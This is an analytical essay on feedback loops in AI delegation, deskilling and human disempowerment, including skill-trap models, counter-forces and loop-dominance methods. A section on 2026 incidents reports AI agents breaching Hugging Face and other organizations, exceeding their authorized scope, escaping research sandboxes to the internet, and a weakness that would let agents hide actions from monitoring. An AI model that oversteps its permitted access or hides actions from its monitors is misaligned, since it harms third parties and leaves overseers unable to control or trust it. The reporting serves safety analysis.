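The worker who chooses freely ends up less productive than before, and knows this in advance. Output stays above its old level for nearly seven years, and the worker values those gains more than the later loss. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss. They reserve the term "augmentation trap" for cases like the manager's, in which the worker would have been better off if nobody had introduced AI. Under the manager's choice, output falls below its old level after about four and a half years, by which time the manager has left. The trap can also arise if the firm ignores the value that skill has for workers outside the job, for example when they look for another one.

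A warning about deskilling would not help, because the manager already understands the situation. Caosun and Aral suggest three measures: tying managers' pay to their workers' later skill, having people regularly work without AI, and designing workflows in which people draft their own analysis first. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the argument to whole organizations. In its calibrations without apprenticeship, a manager with a short horizon values the savings at more than ten times the measurable cost, and no individual's output shows that a cohort has stopped learning.

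But this trap is not self-sustaining. In the example, AI use stays constant whatever happens to skill, so there is no feedback loop. If the manager's successor stopped using AI, the worker's skill would recover. The trap is a conflict over who bears the loss, and a better contract could resolve it.

Feedback appears when β is not 1. If β is above 1, more skilled workers gain more from AI and use it more. They use it less as they lose skill, so the loop is balancing and workers with the same potential converge on the same skill. If β is below 1, workers use AI more as they lose skill, so the loop is reinforcing. Even then, the system has a single end state unless the loop is strong enough to outweigh the tendency of skill to settle at a level set by practice.

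Caosun and Aral argue that a strong enough loop splits workers into two groups even when the decision-maker plans ahead, but their example does not support this. In the example, workers have a potential skill of 5. Those who start below 1.67 end up with none, and those who start above it reach 5. The equations give this threshold for someone who ignores the future entirely. With the paper's discount rate of 10%, a worker with no skill would produce a discounted total of 15 by relying on AI forever and 25 by practising without it, so a worker who planned ahead would not choose the path that Caosun and Aral call optimal.

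A more powerful AI would bring the split back. If the AI alone produced 3 units a year instead of 1.5, a complete beginner would get 30 units from relying on it and 25 from practising. An expert would get 50 from working alone and 37.5 from relying on the AI. Foresight therefore does not rule out two end states, although this comparison covers only all-or-nothing use. Foresight prevents people from becoming dependent by mistake, but beginners would still choose dependence when it is their better option.

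### When AI learns from the people it replaces

*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models a whole economy rather than one worker. Workers try to judge changing conditions, and their skill is the precision of their judgement. Each year they choose how much to delegate to AI, planning ahead over a career that eventually ends. They learn more slowly when they delegate. The AI learns from a record of what all workers have done. Workers who use their own judgement add new information to that record, while those who delegate mostly repeat what is already in it.

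In the model, a worker who gains a little skill uses slightly less AI and so learns faster. This can lock workers into two different skill levels if, somewhere between those levels, one extra unit of skill this year produces more than one extra unit next year. If it always produces less than one, all workers converge to the same level.

Cai proves that this condition can hold for workers who care only about the present. For workers who plan ahead, the result comes from a simulation calibrated to wage growth, staff turnover and early evidence on AI use. In that simulation, some workers become experts, while others stay dependent on AI because rebuilding their skill would take too long to be worthwhile in the rest of their careers. The outcome is worst if all newcomers start at the lowest skill level, as recent graduates might, because that level is below the threshold.

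Because of the shared record, delegation also makes the AI worse for everyone, but each worker's effect is too small to give them a reason to delegate less. Cai compares the market with a planner who accounts for this effect. When newcomers start at the lowest skill level, the planner cuts average AI use from 0.88 to 0.39, and average skill rises from 16.8 to 21.7 on the model's scale. Welfare rises by about 12% in the long run, but the gain is only 0.3% after counting the years of lower output while workers rebuild their skills. The planner still leaves some workers fully dependent on AI, because the losses from retraining the least skilled would exceed the benefits.

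The planner's case assumes that the AI needs fresh human judgement. Cai accepts that AI can improve without it where results can be checked quickly and easily, as in games and formal mathematics. He expects the argument to apply mainly to work such as clinical or legal judgement. If AI learned to improve by itself in that work too, the harm to the shared record would matter less. Workers could still become dependent on AI, because the slower learning that creates the two levels does not depend on that harm.

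## Which forces push back, and do the maps leave them out?

The main loops said to reduce human influence all increase delegation. A map made only of such loops would show runaway change almost by construction, so it matters whether the maps leave out forces that counteract delegation.

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes risks worse. In his view, both treat people as onlookers and neglect conflict, organized resistance and the ability of societies to change course.

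### Missing loops and failing loops

Kulveit and colleagues describe many corrective forces and how AI would weaken them, so the charge that they leave these forces out is wrong as worded. Strikes work because workers are hard to replace, and boycotts work because consumers have money to withhold. Governments limit their abuse of the population partly because their soldiers and police come from it and can refuse orders. The possibility of revolt restrains even dictators, but a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it early.

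Kasirzadeh also allows for temporary recoveries, which appear as zigzags in her sketch of rising risk, but she argues that society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as disruptions accumulate. In her scenario for 2040, a universal basic income meant to help people who have lost their jobs falls short because of political obstacles and companies' resistance to the necessary taxes.

Jedlička's argument about conflict is stronger. He acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, but says they treat it only briefly and assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. They don't consider what would happen if mass unemployment came ten years before a state could automate its police.

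Two loops show what is at stake:

delegation → (+) job losses → (+) protest → (+) legal limits on AI → (−) delegation

delegation → (+) state's power to prevent protest → (−) protest → (+) legal limits on AI → (−) delegation

The loop through job losses is balancing, and the loop through state power is reinforcing. Kulveit and colleagues describe both and expect the reinforcing loop to dominate. A map that showed only the state power loop could be corrected by adding the other, but to show that Kulveit and colleagues are wrong, a critic needs evidence about how strong each loop is and how soon it acts.

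Some maps leave out the balancing loops. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual disempowerment as a flowchart in which capable AI leads to widespread use, which displaces workers, who then cannot afford basic needs. Neither protest nor lost sales slows the spread of AI in this sequence. Because the chain has no feedback, it leads easily to the paper's conclusion that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing AI's integration and meeting people's needs.

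### How people might resist

English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rural protesters destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. Jedlička cites both as evidence that disruptive technology provokes organized resistance. He also says the protests' direct impact was often short-lived, so they are weaker evidence that resistance will work.

He gives some reasons why resistance to AI could be stronger. Many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. Screenwriters have already used a strike to demand rules on AI. Protest also depends on whom people blame, so layoffs that AI did not cause could still turn the public against it.

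Protest and regulation usually lag behind harm by years, but fear of AI could produce a response before the harm arrives. Jedlička calls a break in society caused by the expectation of transformative AI a "social singularity". The anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe starts from the same expectation but speeds up automation. A forecast of mass automation could therefore strengthen both the loop that resists automation and the loop that accelerates it.

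Backlash also provokes opposition. Jedlička expects that people whose incomes depend on AI, from employees of AI companies to infrastructure providers, could form a bloc that defends it. This bloc grows as delegation grows, which makes limits less likely and allows more delegation. Relationships with AI systems could also divide people, as some may grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may feel that AI restricts their freedom and resist it.

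He also expects resistance to vary between countries. The European Union, with its stronger worker protections, may absorb job losses with less social tension. That would also reduce the pressure to limit AI, so a good safety net could weaken this balancing loop while protecting people's incomes. National differences would help less if countries had to compete. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up in the countries where people have lost the most influence.

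AI might also help people resist:

delegation → (+) AI tools that citizens can use → (+) people's ability to coordinate → (+) citizens' leverage over the state → (+) legal protection of human work → (−) delegation

Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with faster-moving institutions. These delegates have no track record. People who used them would still be handing their political judgement to an AI, and companies and governments may have better tools. More direct democracy could also backfire by leaving the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

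Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance will succeed. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them, and he warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves because they often have before. His critique adds loops to the map but doesn't establish how strong they are, and he leaves it to future research to specify when each mechanism would be decisive.

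### What markets might do

Companies need customers, so mass automation could undermine itself:

delegation → (−) wages → (+) consumer spending → (+) companies' sales → (+) delegation

Humayoon gives the last link a minus sign. Even if that sign is wrong, the loop would start late if wages rose before collapsing, as they do in the simulation by Kulveit and colleagues.

Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US GDP, but other buyers could make up for its loss. Suppose total spending is 100, with 70 from consumers and 30 from companies and governments. If consumer spending halves to 35 while companies spend an extra 35 on data centres and machinery, total spending stays at 100. Kulveit and colleagues think almost all economic activity could eventually serve AI operations in this way. If the loop does slow automation, it does so by making people poorer, which does little to protect their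 influence.

A shortage of skilled people should also correct itself:

skilled people → (−) pay for skill → (+) people in training → (+) skilled people

When experts become scarcer, their pay rises, which attracts trainees. This loop is slow wherever an expert takes ten years to train, and it works only if students believe the high pay will last. It fails if AI can fill the gap, because employers then have no reason to pay more. It would work best for whatever AI cannot supply, which might include originality if widespread AI use makes people's work more alike.

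The strongest historical evidence for a balancing force concerns tasks that machines can't yet do. Past automation left people with other work, and Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI takes over nine hours of a ten-hour job, a person can finish 40 jobs in a 40-hour week instead of four. The remaining hour of human work may become very valuable if customers want that many jobs done. The person who does it also has bargaining power, because the job can't be finished without them.

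High pay for the last hour also makes it the most profitable hour to automate:

delegation → (+) pay for the remaining human tasks → (+) investment in automating them → (+) delegation

This loop is reinforcing. Workers' leverage lasts only as long as the remaining tasks are hard to automate, and it could disappear sooner if displaced workers all compete to do them. A century of stable labour shares is weak evidence about what happens when few such tasks are left, since no economy has been in that position.

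The supply of power and chips physically limits delegation to AI. More delegation requires more computing, which raises the price of chips and electricity and so discourages further delegation. New power plants and chip factories take years to build, so a shortage could slow AI for a while. More efficient models weaken this limit much faster than new construction does. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra, released only about two months earlier, by 5.2% on a test of professional tasks at less than a third of the cost. If costs fell that much across all tasks, the same budget would pay for more than three times as many.

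Resource scarcity can slow AI, but it can also hurt people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Households could then pay more for electricity because of the same shortage that was expected to restrain automation.

### From incident to response in 2026

Visible failures should also reduce delegation, especially if companies have to pay for the harm:

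delegation → (+) failures that people notice → (+) cost of AI to those who use it → (−) delegation

Liability works only if victims can show what went wrong and who was responsible. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee it closely, so victims might struggle to prove either.

Events in the second half of 2026 show how one version of this loop behaves. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and says the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

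Six days after that run restarted, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model exceeds its authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none. These are the company's own results on one test. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

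This time OpenAI responded at once. It stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

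Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. InfoCity reports that both reached OpenAI's "critical" risk level for cybersecurity, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach the "high" level for speeding up AI development. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters.

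Anthropic, a rival developer, took longer to disclose its incidents. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic revealed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

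The loop from incident to response therefore exists, and at OpenAI it became faster. It was also strong enough to stop a release. But the pauses lasted weeks at most, and more capable models soon followed. The companies themselves decided when to stop and when to resume, and their aim was to make AI safe enough to use, not to use less of it. OpenAI told customers that they could delegate to Astra with greater confidence, which points to a different loop:

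delegation → (+) failures that people notice → (+) safeguards → (+) trust in AI → (+) delegation

This loop is reinforcing. Good safeguards reduce failures, which removes a reason to limit the use of AI. A series of incidents and successful repairs could leave a society safer from rogue agents but more dependent on AI.

These loops depend on somebody noticing the failure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents after a broad review that began with the July incident. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production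 safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

Even a fix that already exists can reach users late. During its tests, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version at the time, so users of the old version stayed exposed for months.

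Governments moved more slowly. The National Law Review reports that an EU law in force since 27 July postponed duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most powerful models, takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq. Lawmakers had begun work on both before the July break-in, so neither shows how quickly a legislature would respond to such an incident. But they show that a year or more can pass between a decision to regulate and when companies must comply.

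These incidents were security failures, with an identifiable victim and an obvious fix. A gradual loss of skill or political influence has neither, so the response would probably be slower.

### How strong must a counter-force be?

A small model from work on AI governance, part of a larger model of AI development and regulation, treats the question as a race between a capacity and whatever limits it. Its makers described it in words, and these equations are a reconstruction:

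gap = capacity − limits

change in capacity = *a* × gap

change in limits = *k* × gap

Capacity could stand for how much work AI does. Limits are the rules, safeguards and shortages that hold it back, measured on the same scale. The gap is the part of capacity that nothing yet restrains. Capacity grows at a rate of *a* × gap and limits grow at a rate of *k* × gap, so the gap changes at a rate of (*a* − *k*) × gap. If *k* is smaller than *a*, the gap widens and capacity grows exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays the same and capacity grows in a straight line. If *k* is larger, the gap closes and capacity levels off.

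Suppose capacity starts at 100, limits start at zero and *a* is 20% a year.

| Year | Capacity if *k* is 10% | Capacity if *k* is 20% | Capacity if *k* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 230 | 200 | 179 |
| 10 | 444 | 300 | 226 |
| 20 | 1,378 | 500 | 273 |

Capacity levels off at 300, three times its starting level, when *k* is 30%, and at 2,100 when *k* is 21%. A counter-force can therefore be strong enough to stop growth and still allow a large change first. The starting capacity affects how high the curve goes, but only the ratio of *k* to *a* determines its shape. That ratio is hard to judge early on, because all three curves have risen by roughly 80% to 130% after five years.

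A training pause does little in this model. If capacity stops growing for 11 days and then grows at the old rate again, the curve moves 11 days to the right. To change the curve's shape, companies or governments would also have to respond more strongly to every later increase in capacity.

Delay makes matters worse even when the counter-force is strong enough. Suppose *k* is 30%, but limits respond to the gap as it was three years earlier and do nothing for the first three years. Capacity then climbs to about 387 in the twelfth year before falling back towards 300. If the delay is longer than about 3.8 years, capacity never settles and its swings grow, because limits keep tightening after the gap has closed and loosening after it has reopened. In practice, capacity might not fall back at all. If reliance on AI becomes self-sustaining at 350, the delayed limits come too late, although the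 same limits would have prevented this without the delay.

The model also assumes that limits last, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Suppose *k* is again 30% and there is no delay, but 5% of existing limits erode each year through lobbying, evasion or neglect. In the long run, limits settle at three-quarters of capacity, and the unrestrained quarter keeps capacity growing at 5% a year instead of levelling off. In the model, any steady rate of erosion, however small, keeps capacity growing, because new limits appear only in response to a gap, and a gap also feeds growth. To stop growth, somebody would have to maintain the old limits even when nothing seemed to be going wrong.

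## How can one tell which loop is driving the system?

In the model of capacity and limits, comparing two numbers shows whether growth will stop. Most models have more loops, and their strengths change during a run. A loop, or a group of loops, is dominant when it accounts for most of a variable's behaviour over a given period. Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, set the threshold at half of the change in all the stocks connected by feedback.

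A causal loop diagram can't show dominance, because its arrows keep the same signs while the strengths behind them change.

### Adoption as the simplest case

In the earlier example of firms adopting a product, let *x* be the share that has adopted and *r* the rate at which adopters win over others. Then

speed of adoption = *rx*(1 − *x*).

To see which loop is driving the system, an analyst calculates how a small increase in adoption would change this speed. For each additional unit of adoption, the reinforcing loop through persuasion adds *r*(1 − *x*) to it, and the balancing loop through the shrinking pool of non-adopters subtracts *rx*. With *r* set to 1, the values are as follows.

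| Share adopted | Speed | Reinforcing part | Balancing part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

To tell which loop dominates, the analyst has to know whether adoption is speeding up or slowing down. Speed alone isn't enough, because adoption is equally fast at 0.2, where the reinforcing loop dominates, and at 0.8, where the balancing loop does.

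For systems with one stock, Richardson's *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity* defines a shift in dominance as the point where the sum changes sign, here at 0.5. It shows that a shift is impossible if the speed is a linear function of the stock. For example, without delays, each of the two offices that differed only in the strengths of their loops keeps the same dominant loop forever.

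Richardson notes that his definition misses shifts between loops of the same polarity. If competition drove delegation at first and loss of skill drove it later, the sum could stay positive throughout, even though the two causes would need different remedies.

### Switching a loop off

In *A Behavioral Approach to Feedback Loop Dominance Analysis*, Ford proposes a test that needs only repeated simulation. It classifies curves as linear (constant speed), exponential (speeding up) or logarithmic (slowing down).

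1. Choose a variable and a period in which its curve has a single type.
2. Choose a loop and disable it, by fixing something that belongs to no other loop.
3. Run the model again. If the curve changes type, the loop dominates that variable in that period.
4. Restore the loop and repeat the test for other loops and periods.

Ford's example is a construction project in which each finished task makes another one available (reinforcing) and also leaves fewer tasks to do (balancing). Progress is linear until day 27 and then slows. Without the reinforcing loop, progress slows from the start, so the reinforcing loop dominates until day 27. Without the balancing loop, progress speeds up during the first seven days, so the balancing loop also dominates during those days. Progress is linear at first because two strong loops offset each other. Delegation could likewise grow steadily because a balancing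 loop offsets a strong reinforcing loop, and then accelerate if the balancing loop failed.

The result can depend on how the analyst disables the loop, so *The Ford Method* replaces the single fixed value with a range.

### Tracing the strongest pathway

The pathway participation method works backwards from one variable. In *Using Digest to Implement the Pathway Participation Method*, Mojtahedzadeh, Andersen and Richardson describe software that divides the variable's curve into phases and finds the causal path that contributes most to each. It then moves to the stock where that path begins and repeats the search. It stops when it returns to a stock it has already visited, which closes a loop, or when it reaches an outside cause.

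The method has been applied to a model of a region whose industry grows until it runs short of water. A reinforcing loop drives the first 24 years of growth. Then a balancing loop, in which dwindling reserves restrict water use, slows the growth and later causes an accelerating decline. The balancing loop is the most influential one during that decline, though a novice might look for a reinforcing loop behind it. Similarly, an accelerating loss of human influence would not prove that the losses were reinforcing one another.

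### Strengthening a loop slightly

Eigenvalue elasticity analysis covers the whole model at once. The analyst approximates the model at one moment by linear equations and calculates their eigenvalues, the numbers that describe its basic patterns of behaviour. A positive eigenvalue means exponential growth, a negative one means settling down, and a pair of complex ones means oscillation. The analyst then works out how much each eigenvalue (λ) changes when a link or loop of strength *g* becomes slightly stronger:

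elasticity = (change in λ ÷ change in *g*) × (*g* ÷ λ).

In the model of capacity and limits, for example, the unrestrained gap grows at *a* − *k*. If *a* is 20% and *k* is 10%, the eigenvalue is 10%. Raising *a* by 1% of its value, to 20.2%, raises the eigenvalue by 2% of its value, to 10.2%, so the elasticity with respect to *a* is 2. The elasticity with respect to *k* is −1. At these values, a small proportional change in *a*, which drives growth, has twice the effect of the same proportional change in *k*, which limits it.

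Kampmann and Oliva (2008) review this and other methods in *Structural dominance analysis and theory building in system dynamics*, and give an example from Sterman's model of long economic waves. In that model, late deliveries lead customers to order more, which makes deliveries later still. An elasticity analysis showed that this loop had a negligible effect on the waves, although modellers had thought it did much to amplify them. The method's drawback is that eigenvalues are abstract and don't correspond directly to the path of any one variable.

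### Scoring every loop

Loops That Matter, the method of Schoenberg and colleagues, uses values from an ordinary simulation. At each step, the software calculates

link score = |change in the effect due to this cause alone ÷ total change in the effect| × sign of the link

loop score = product of all the link scores around the loop

relative loop score = loop score ÷ sum of the absolute scores of all connected loops.

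Suppose a team delegates five more tasks this week than last, and would have delegated four more if only deadline pressure had changed. The link from deadline pressure to delegation then scores 0.8. In the adoption example, at *x* = 0.2, the reinforcing loop has a relative loop score of 80% and the balancing loop has one of −20%, where the minus sign marks the balancing loop's polarity.

The original method used a separate formula for links from flows to stocks, and its scores depended on how the modeller drew the flows. *Improving Loops that Matter* (Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein) later corrected this. Suppose a firm trains five reviewers one year and ten the next, while departures rise from four to five. The old formula divided the second year's five departures by that year's net gain of five, giving departures a score of magnitude 1. If the modeller instead combined training and departures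 into a single net flow, departures scored 0.25, although the model was mathematically the same. The new formula divides the change in departures (one) by the change in the net gain (four), which gives 0.25 either way.

### A delegation model by hand

The figures below come from applying the pathway method to the equations in Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill and delegation. Their own analysis doesn't use loop dominance.

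Their first person starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks. At that moment skill is rising at 0.0432 per unit of time and delegation at 0.0693. What changes the speed of skill is

effect of skill on its own speed + effect of delegation on that speed × (speed of delegation ÷ speed of skill)

= −0.276 − 0.336 × 1.604 = −0.276 − 0.539 = −0.815.

The minus sign means that skill is rising more and more slowly. Delegation accounts for about two-thirds of the slowdown.

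The next step is to do the same for delegation. Its effect on its own speed is 0.132 and the effect of skill is −0.471, for a total of −0.339. Skill is the stronger influence, so the trace returns to skill and closes the loop. The reinforcing loop between skill and delegation is therefore already the most influential one while the person is still improving.

By time 4, skill is falling and delegation's contribution has changed from −0.54 to about +0.8, although the loop itself hasn't changed. In this method, the sign shows whether a pathway works with the variable's current movement (plus) or against it (minus). In Loops That Matter, the sign shows the loop's polarity, so the loop would count as reinforcing at both times.

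The loop between skill and delegation starts with a relative loop score of about 56% under the corrected formula, slightly above the 50% that Schoenberg and colleagues require for dominance. That figure treats the effect of delegation on itself as one loop. If the modeller splits that effect into a reinforcing part and a balancing part, as in the adoption example, the score drops to 41%. Schoenberg and colleagues think that rewriting a model's equations is unlikely to change the ranking of its loops. Here the loop between skill and delegation still ranks first after the split, but it is no longer dominant by their threshold.

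### Dominance, visible decline and the point of no return

A warning that "the reinforcing loop has taken over" is easy to confuse with a warning that it is too late to turn back. An invented office shows the difference. Staff pick up the habit of delegating from colleagues. Lost practice, which grows with the share of tasks delegated (*d*), encourages the habit, and managers' corrections, with a strength of 0.3, discourage it:

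change in *d* = *d*(1 − *d*)(*d* − 0.3).

Left alone, the office returns to no delegation if it starts below the basin boundary of 30% and moves to full delegation if it starts above it. By Richardson's definition, however, reinforcing feedback is dominant from about 14% to 73%.

Now suppose the employer overrides this process and raises delegation by four percentage points a year, starting from zero. Experienced staff catch most of the AI's errors until it does half the work, and customers notice a decline only then.

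| Event | Share delegated | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing feedback becomes dominant | 14% | 3.4 |
| The office crosses the basin boundary | 30% | 7.5 |
| Customers notice the decline | 50% | 12.5 |

If the employer dropped the policy in year 5, with delegation at 20%, delegation would fall back to zero, and the fall would speed up at first. Reinforcing feedback amplifies movement in either direction, so between 14% and 30% this feedback helps the office recover. If the employer waited for customers to complain, it would act five years too late. But if customers noticed errors when delegation reached 20%, their complaints would arrive two and a half years before the boundary.

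The boundary can also move. If budget cuts halved the strength of managers' corrections to 0.15, an office at 20% would suddenly be on the wrong side, even though its staff and their work had not changed. A better AI has the same effect in Huang and Vishnoi's model. They also prove that when conditions are fixed, every path stays on the side where it starts. Crossing the boundary therefore takes an outside push or a change in conditions, so those are the first places to look for a cause.

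### Why analyses disagree

All these results apply to a model with particular equations, parameters and starting values. If the model leaves out a loop, no method can find that loop dominant. Schoenberg and colleagues warn that loop scores may explain little when outside forces drive most of a model's behaviour, as steadily improving AI might. Their method also gives every loop a score of zero once a system stops changing, so it can't show what keeps an organization fully dependent.

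The methods often agree, but they sometimes identify different loops. Schoenberg and colleagues compare several analyses of a model in which yeast cells multiply and produce alcohol that eventually kills them. For the phase when the population begins to collapse, their method and the pathway method both identify the loop in which alcohol increases deaths. Ford's test adds the loop in which alcohol slows reproduction, while eigenvalue analysis instead adds the loop for ordinary deaths.

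The methods disagree more when a system oscillates. In a model of a factory's inventory and workforce, the pathway method attributes the cycle to two loops that alternate in dominance, while Loops That Matter and eigenvalue analysis attribute it to one loop throughout. Kampmann and Oliva favor the single-loop explanation because the pathway measure changes sign twice in every cycle even if the system's structure stays the same.

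Large models have too many loops to examine one by one. *Finding the Loops that Matter* (2020) counts 43,722,744 in Forrester's model of a city, and its search method will probably find strong loops but may miss the strongest. Eigenvalue analysis usually reduces the number by choosing a set of independent loops, from which all the others can be built. But a loop's importance then depends on which set the analyst chose. Kampmann and Oliva also found "phantom loops", which cancel each other out by logical necessity but can still receive high scores. An analyst who claims that one loop drives disempowerment should therefore check that the result holds under a second method and when the equations are written differently.

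### What real data could show

Outside a model, nobody can switch off a loop and rerun history. The shape of a curve is weak evidence of which loop is driving the system, because delegation could accelerate as a result of lost skill, competition or simply better AI.

Early-warning statistics use small fluctuations instead. In the two-valley landscape, the ball returns more slowly after a small push as its valley gets shallower. Suppose that half of any disturbance to an office's delegation remains a month later. Random monthly shocks then produce fluctuations with 1.3 times the variance of the shocks, compared with 5.3 times if nine-tenths of a disturbance remains. The correlation between delegation in one month and the next also rises, from 0.5 to 0.9. An analyst who saw both the variance and the correlation increase might suspect that the current state was becoming less stable.

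Both signs can be false alarms. Larger shocks, such as a run of major software releases, raise the variance, and shocks that last several months raise the correlation. The signs can also be absent when the danger is real. In the invented office, weaker corrections by managers would slow the recovery from small disturbances and might give a warning. The employer's policy of delegating more each year would give none, because it pushes the office towards the tipping point without slowing that recovery.

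Short records make the problem worse. With 20 yearly observations and a true correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.19, so an analyst could not reliably tell 0.5 from 0.7. Even a good test would produce many false alarms if few organizations were near a boundary. If 5 out of 100 organizations were near one, a test that flagged 80% of those and 10% of the rest would flag about 13 or 14, only four of them correctly.

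An experiment that weakens one link would be more informative and would come closer to Ford's test. A company could give all its teams the same AI and let them choose how much to delegate, but have a randomly selected half practise regularly without it. If those teams kept more of their skill and later chose to delegate less, the skill loop would be operating, and the difference in delegation between the groups would show how much of the growth in delegation that amount of practice could prevent. To find the basin boundary, the company would also have to start teams at different levels of delegation and follow them long enough to see whether they converged.

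## What should a model of AI and society include?

The loops that an analysis can find depend on the model's boundary, which separates what the model explains from what it takes as given and what it leaves out. RealKM (2017), an online magazine about knowledge management, gives the example of a model of hamsters whose survival depends on temperature. The modeller can feed in past temperatures without simulating the weather.

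A model of hamsters can take the weather as given because hamsters don't change it. But AI and society affect most of the things that influence them. The price of AI depends partly on how many people buy it, and the rules for AI depend partly on who can afford to lobby.

### Explaining behaviour from within

Forrester's rule is that a model's boundary should include whatever is essential to the behaviour under study. He also told modellers to look for the smallest set of components that can produce that behaviour. Richardson (2010), in *Reflections on the Foundations of System Dynamics and Systems Thinking*, calls this the endogenous point of view and considers it the foundation of the field. Feedback loops follow from this view, because if no cause comes from outside the boundary, every chain of causes must eventually return to where it began.

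Forrester modelled a company that had an unlimited market and still went out of business. It added capacity only when deliveries took longer than its target, but it based the target on past delivery times. As deliveries slowed, the target got longer too, so the company never invested enough. The model shows that such a policy is enough to ruin a company, but not that it caused a real company's falling sales, since that company's market may have shrunk.

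Richardson also shows that a policy can wrongly appear to work when a modeller takes too much as given. In a simplified version of Forrester's city model, a jobs programme lets every business hire 30% more people. Unemployment drops, people move to the city for work, and unemployment returns to its old level. If a modeller replaced the simulated population with a careful statistical forecast, nobody could move to the city in response, and the programme would appear to lower unemployment permanently.

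In a boundary-adequacy test, the modeller brings an omitted or outside influence into the model, runs it again and checks whether the conclusion changes. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), for example, models only human capability and delegation, and finds that decline becomes irreversible beyond a threshold. It lists adding social networks, productivity and wages among its priorities for further work. Adding wages could overturn the finding, because people might relearn scarce skills if those skills paid better. Adding networks could strengthen it if people delegate because their colleagues do.

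### A model of pausing AI

In *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues (June 2026) describe a simulation they built at AI Safety Camp, a programme for team research projects. The small model of capacity and limits discussed earlier came from the same work. The full model has three layers. "Reality" contains the technology and the market, "Perception" contains present and future harms, and "Response" contains public concern, activism, lobbying and regulation, which in turn affects Reality.

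Each advance in AI makes further advances easier and attracts investment. Safety research also benefits from better AI, but more capable systems are harder to control. Growing harm angers the public and leads to rules that slow AI development. Activists speed up this response, and companies with money at stake obstruct it.

The team struggled to keep the model small, and used rules for admitting variables instead of fixing a boundary in advance. Each variable had to help complete a feedback loop in a causal story, and each story had to concern limits on AI capability and be supported by research. The team broke a variable into parts only if it mattered to the whole model, behaved differently from known patterns, and needed more inputs to correct this. These rules suit a question about pausing AI but would suit a model of disempowerment less well, because they give no reason to include lost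 skill or income unless it affects limits on AI.

The variables run on scales from 0 to 1. For AI capability, 1 means "full AGI", at which point many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. The common scale keeps the equations simple, but a capability of 0.5 is as hard to interpret as the scores in a fuzzy cognitive map. The model also represents separate events as a steady "incident rate". It therefore treats ten incidents that each harm 100 people the same as one that harms 1,000, though perhaps only the large one would lead to a new law.

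The team's main finding is that pressure for regulation weakens and slows at each of many steps between an advance in AI and a government's response. For example, if each of five steps passed on 70% of the pressure, 17% would reach the government. A transparency law that prevented all loss at one step would raise that to 24%. The team therefore also looks for steps that could amplify the pressure, such as a public that overreacts to an incident.

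WillPetillo and colleagues say they have not yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the model's numbers to see whether its results hold. The intended users, activists and policymakers, can therefore adjust its settings without knowing which ones matter most. WillPetillo and colleagues regard the causal structure as the main product and use the output mostly as a check. When a result looked implausible, they reconsidered the logic behind it. This is a good way to find mistakes, but it makes plausible output weak evidence for the finished model.

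### A labour market with a threshold

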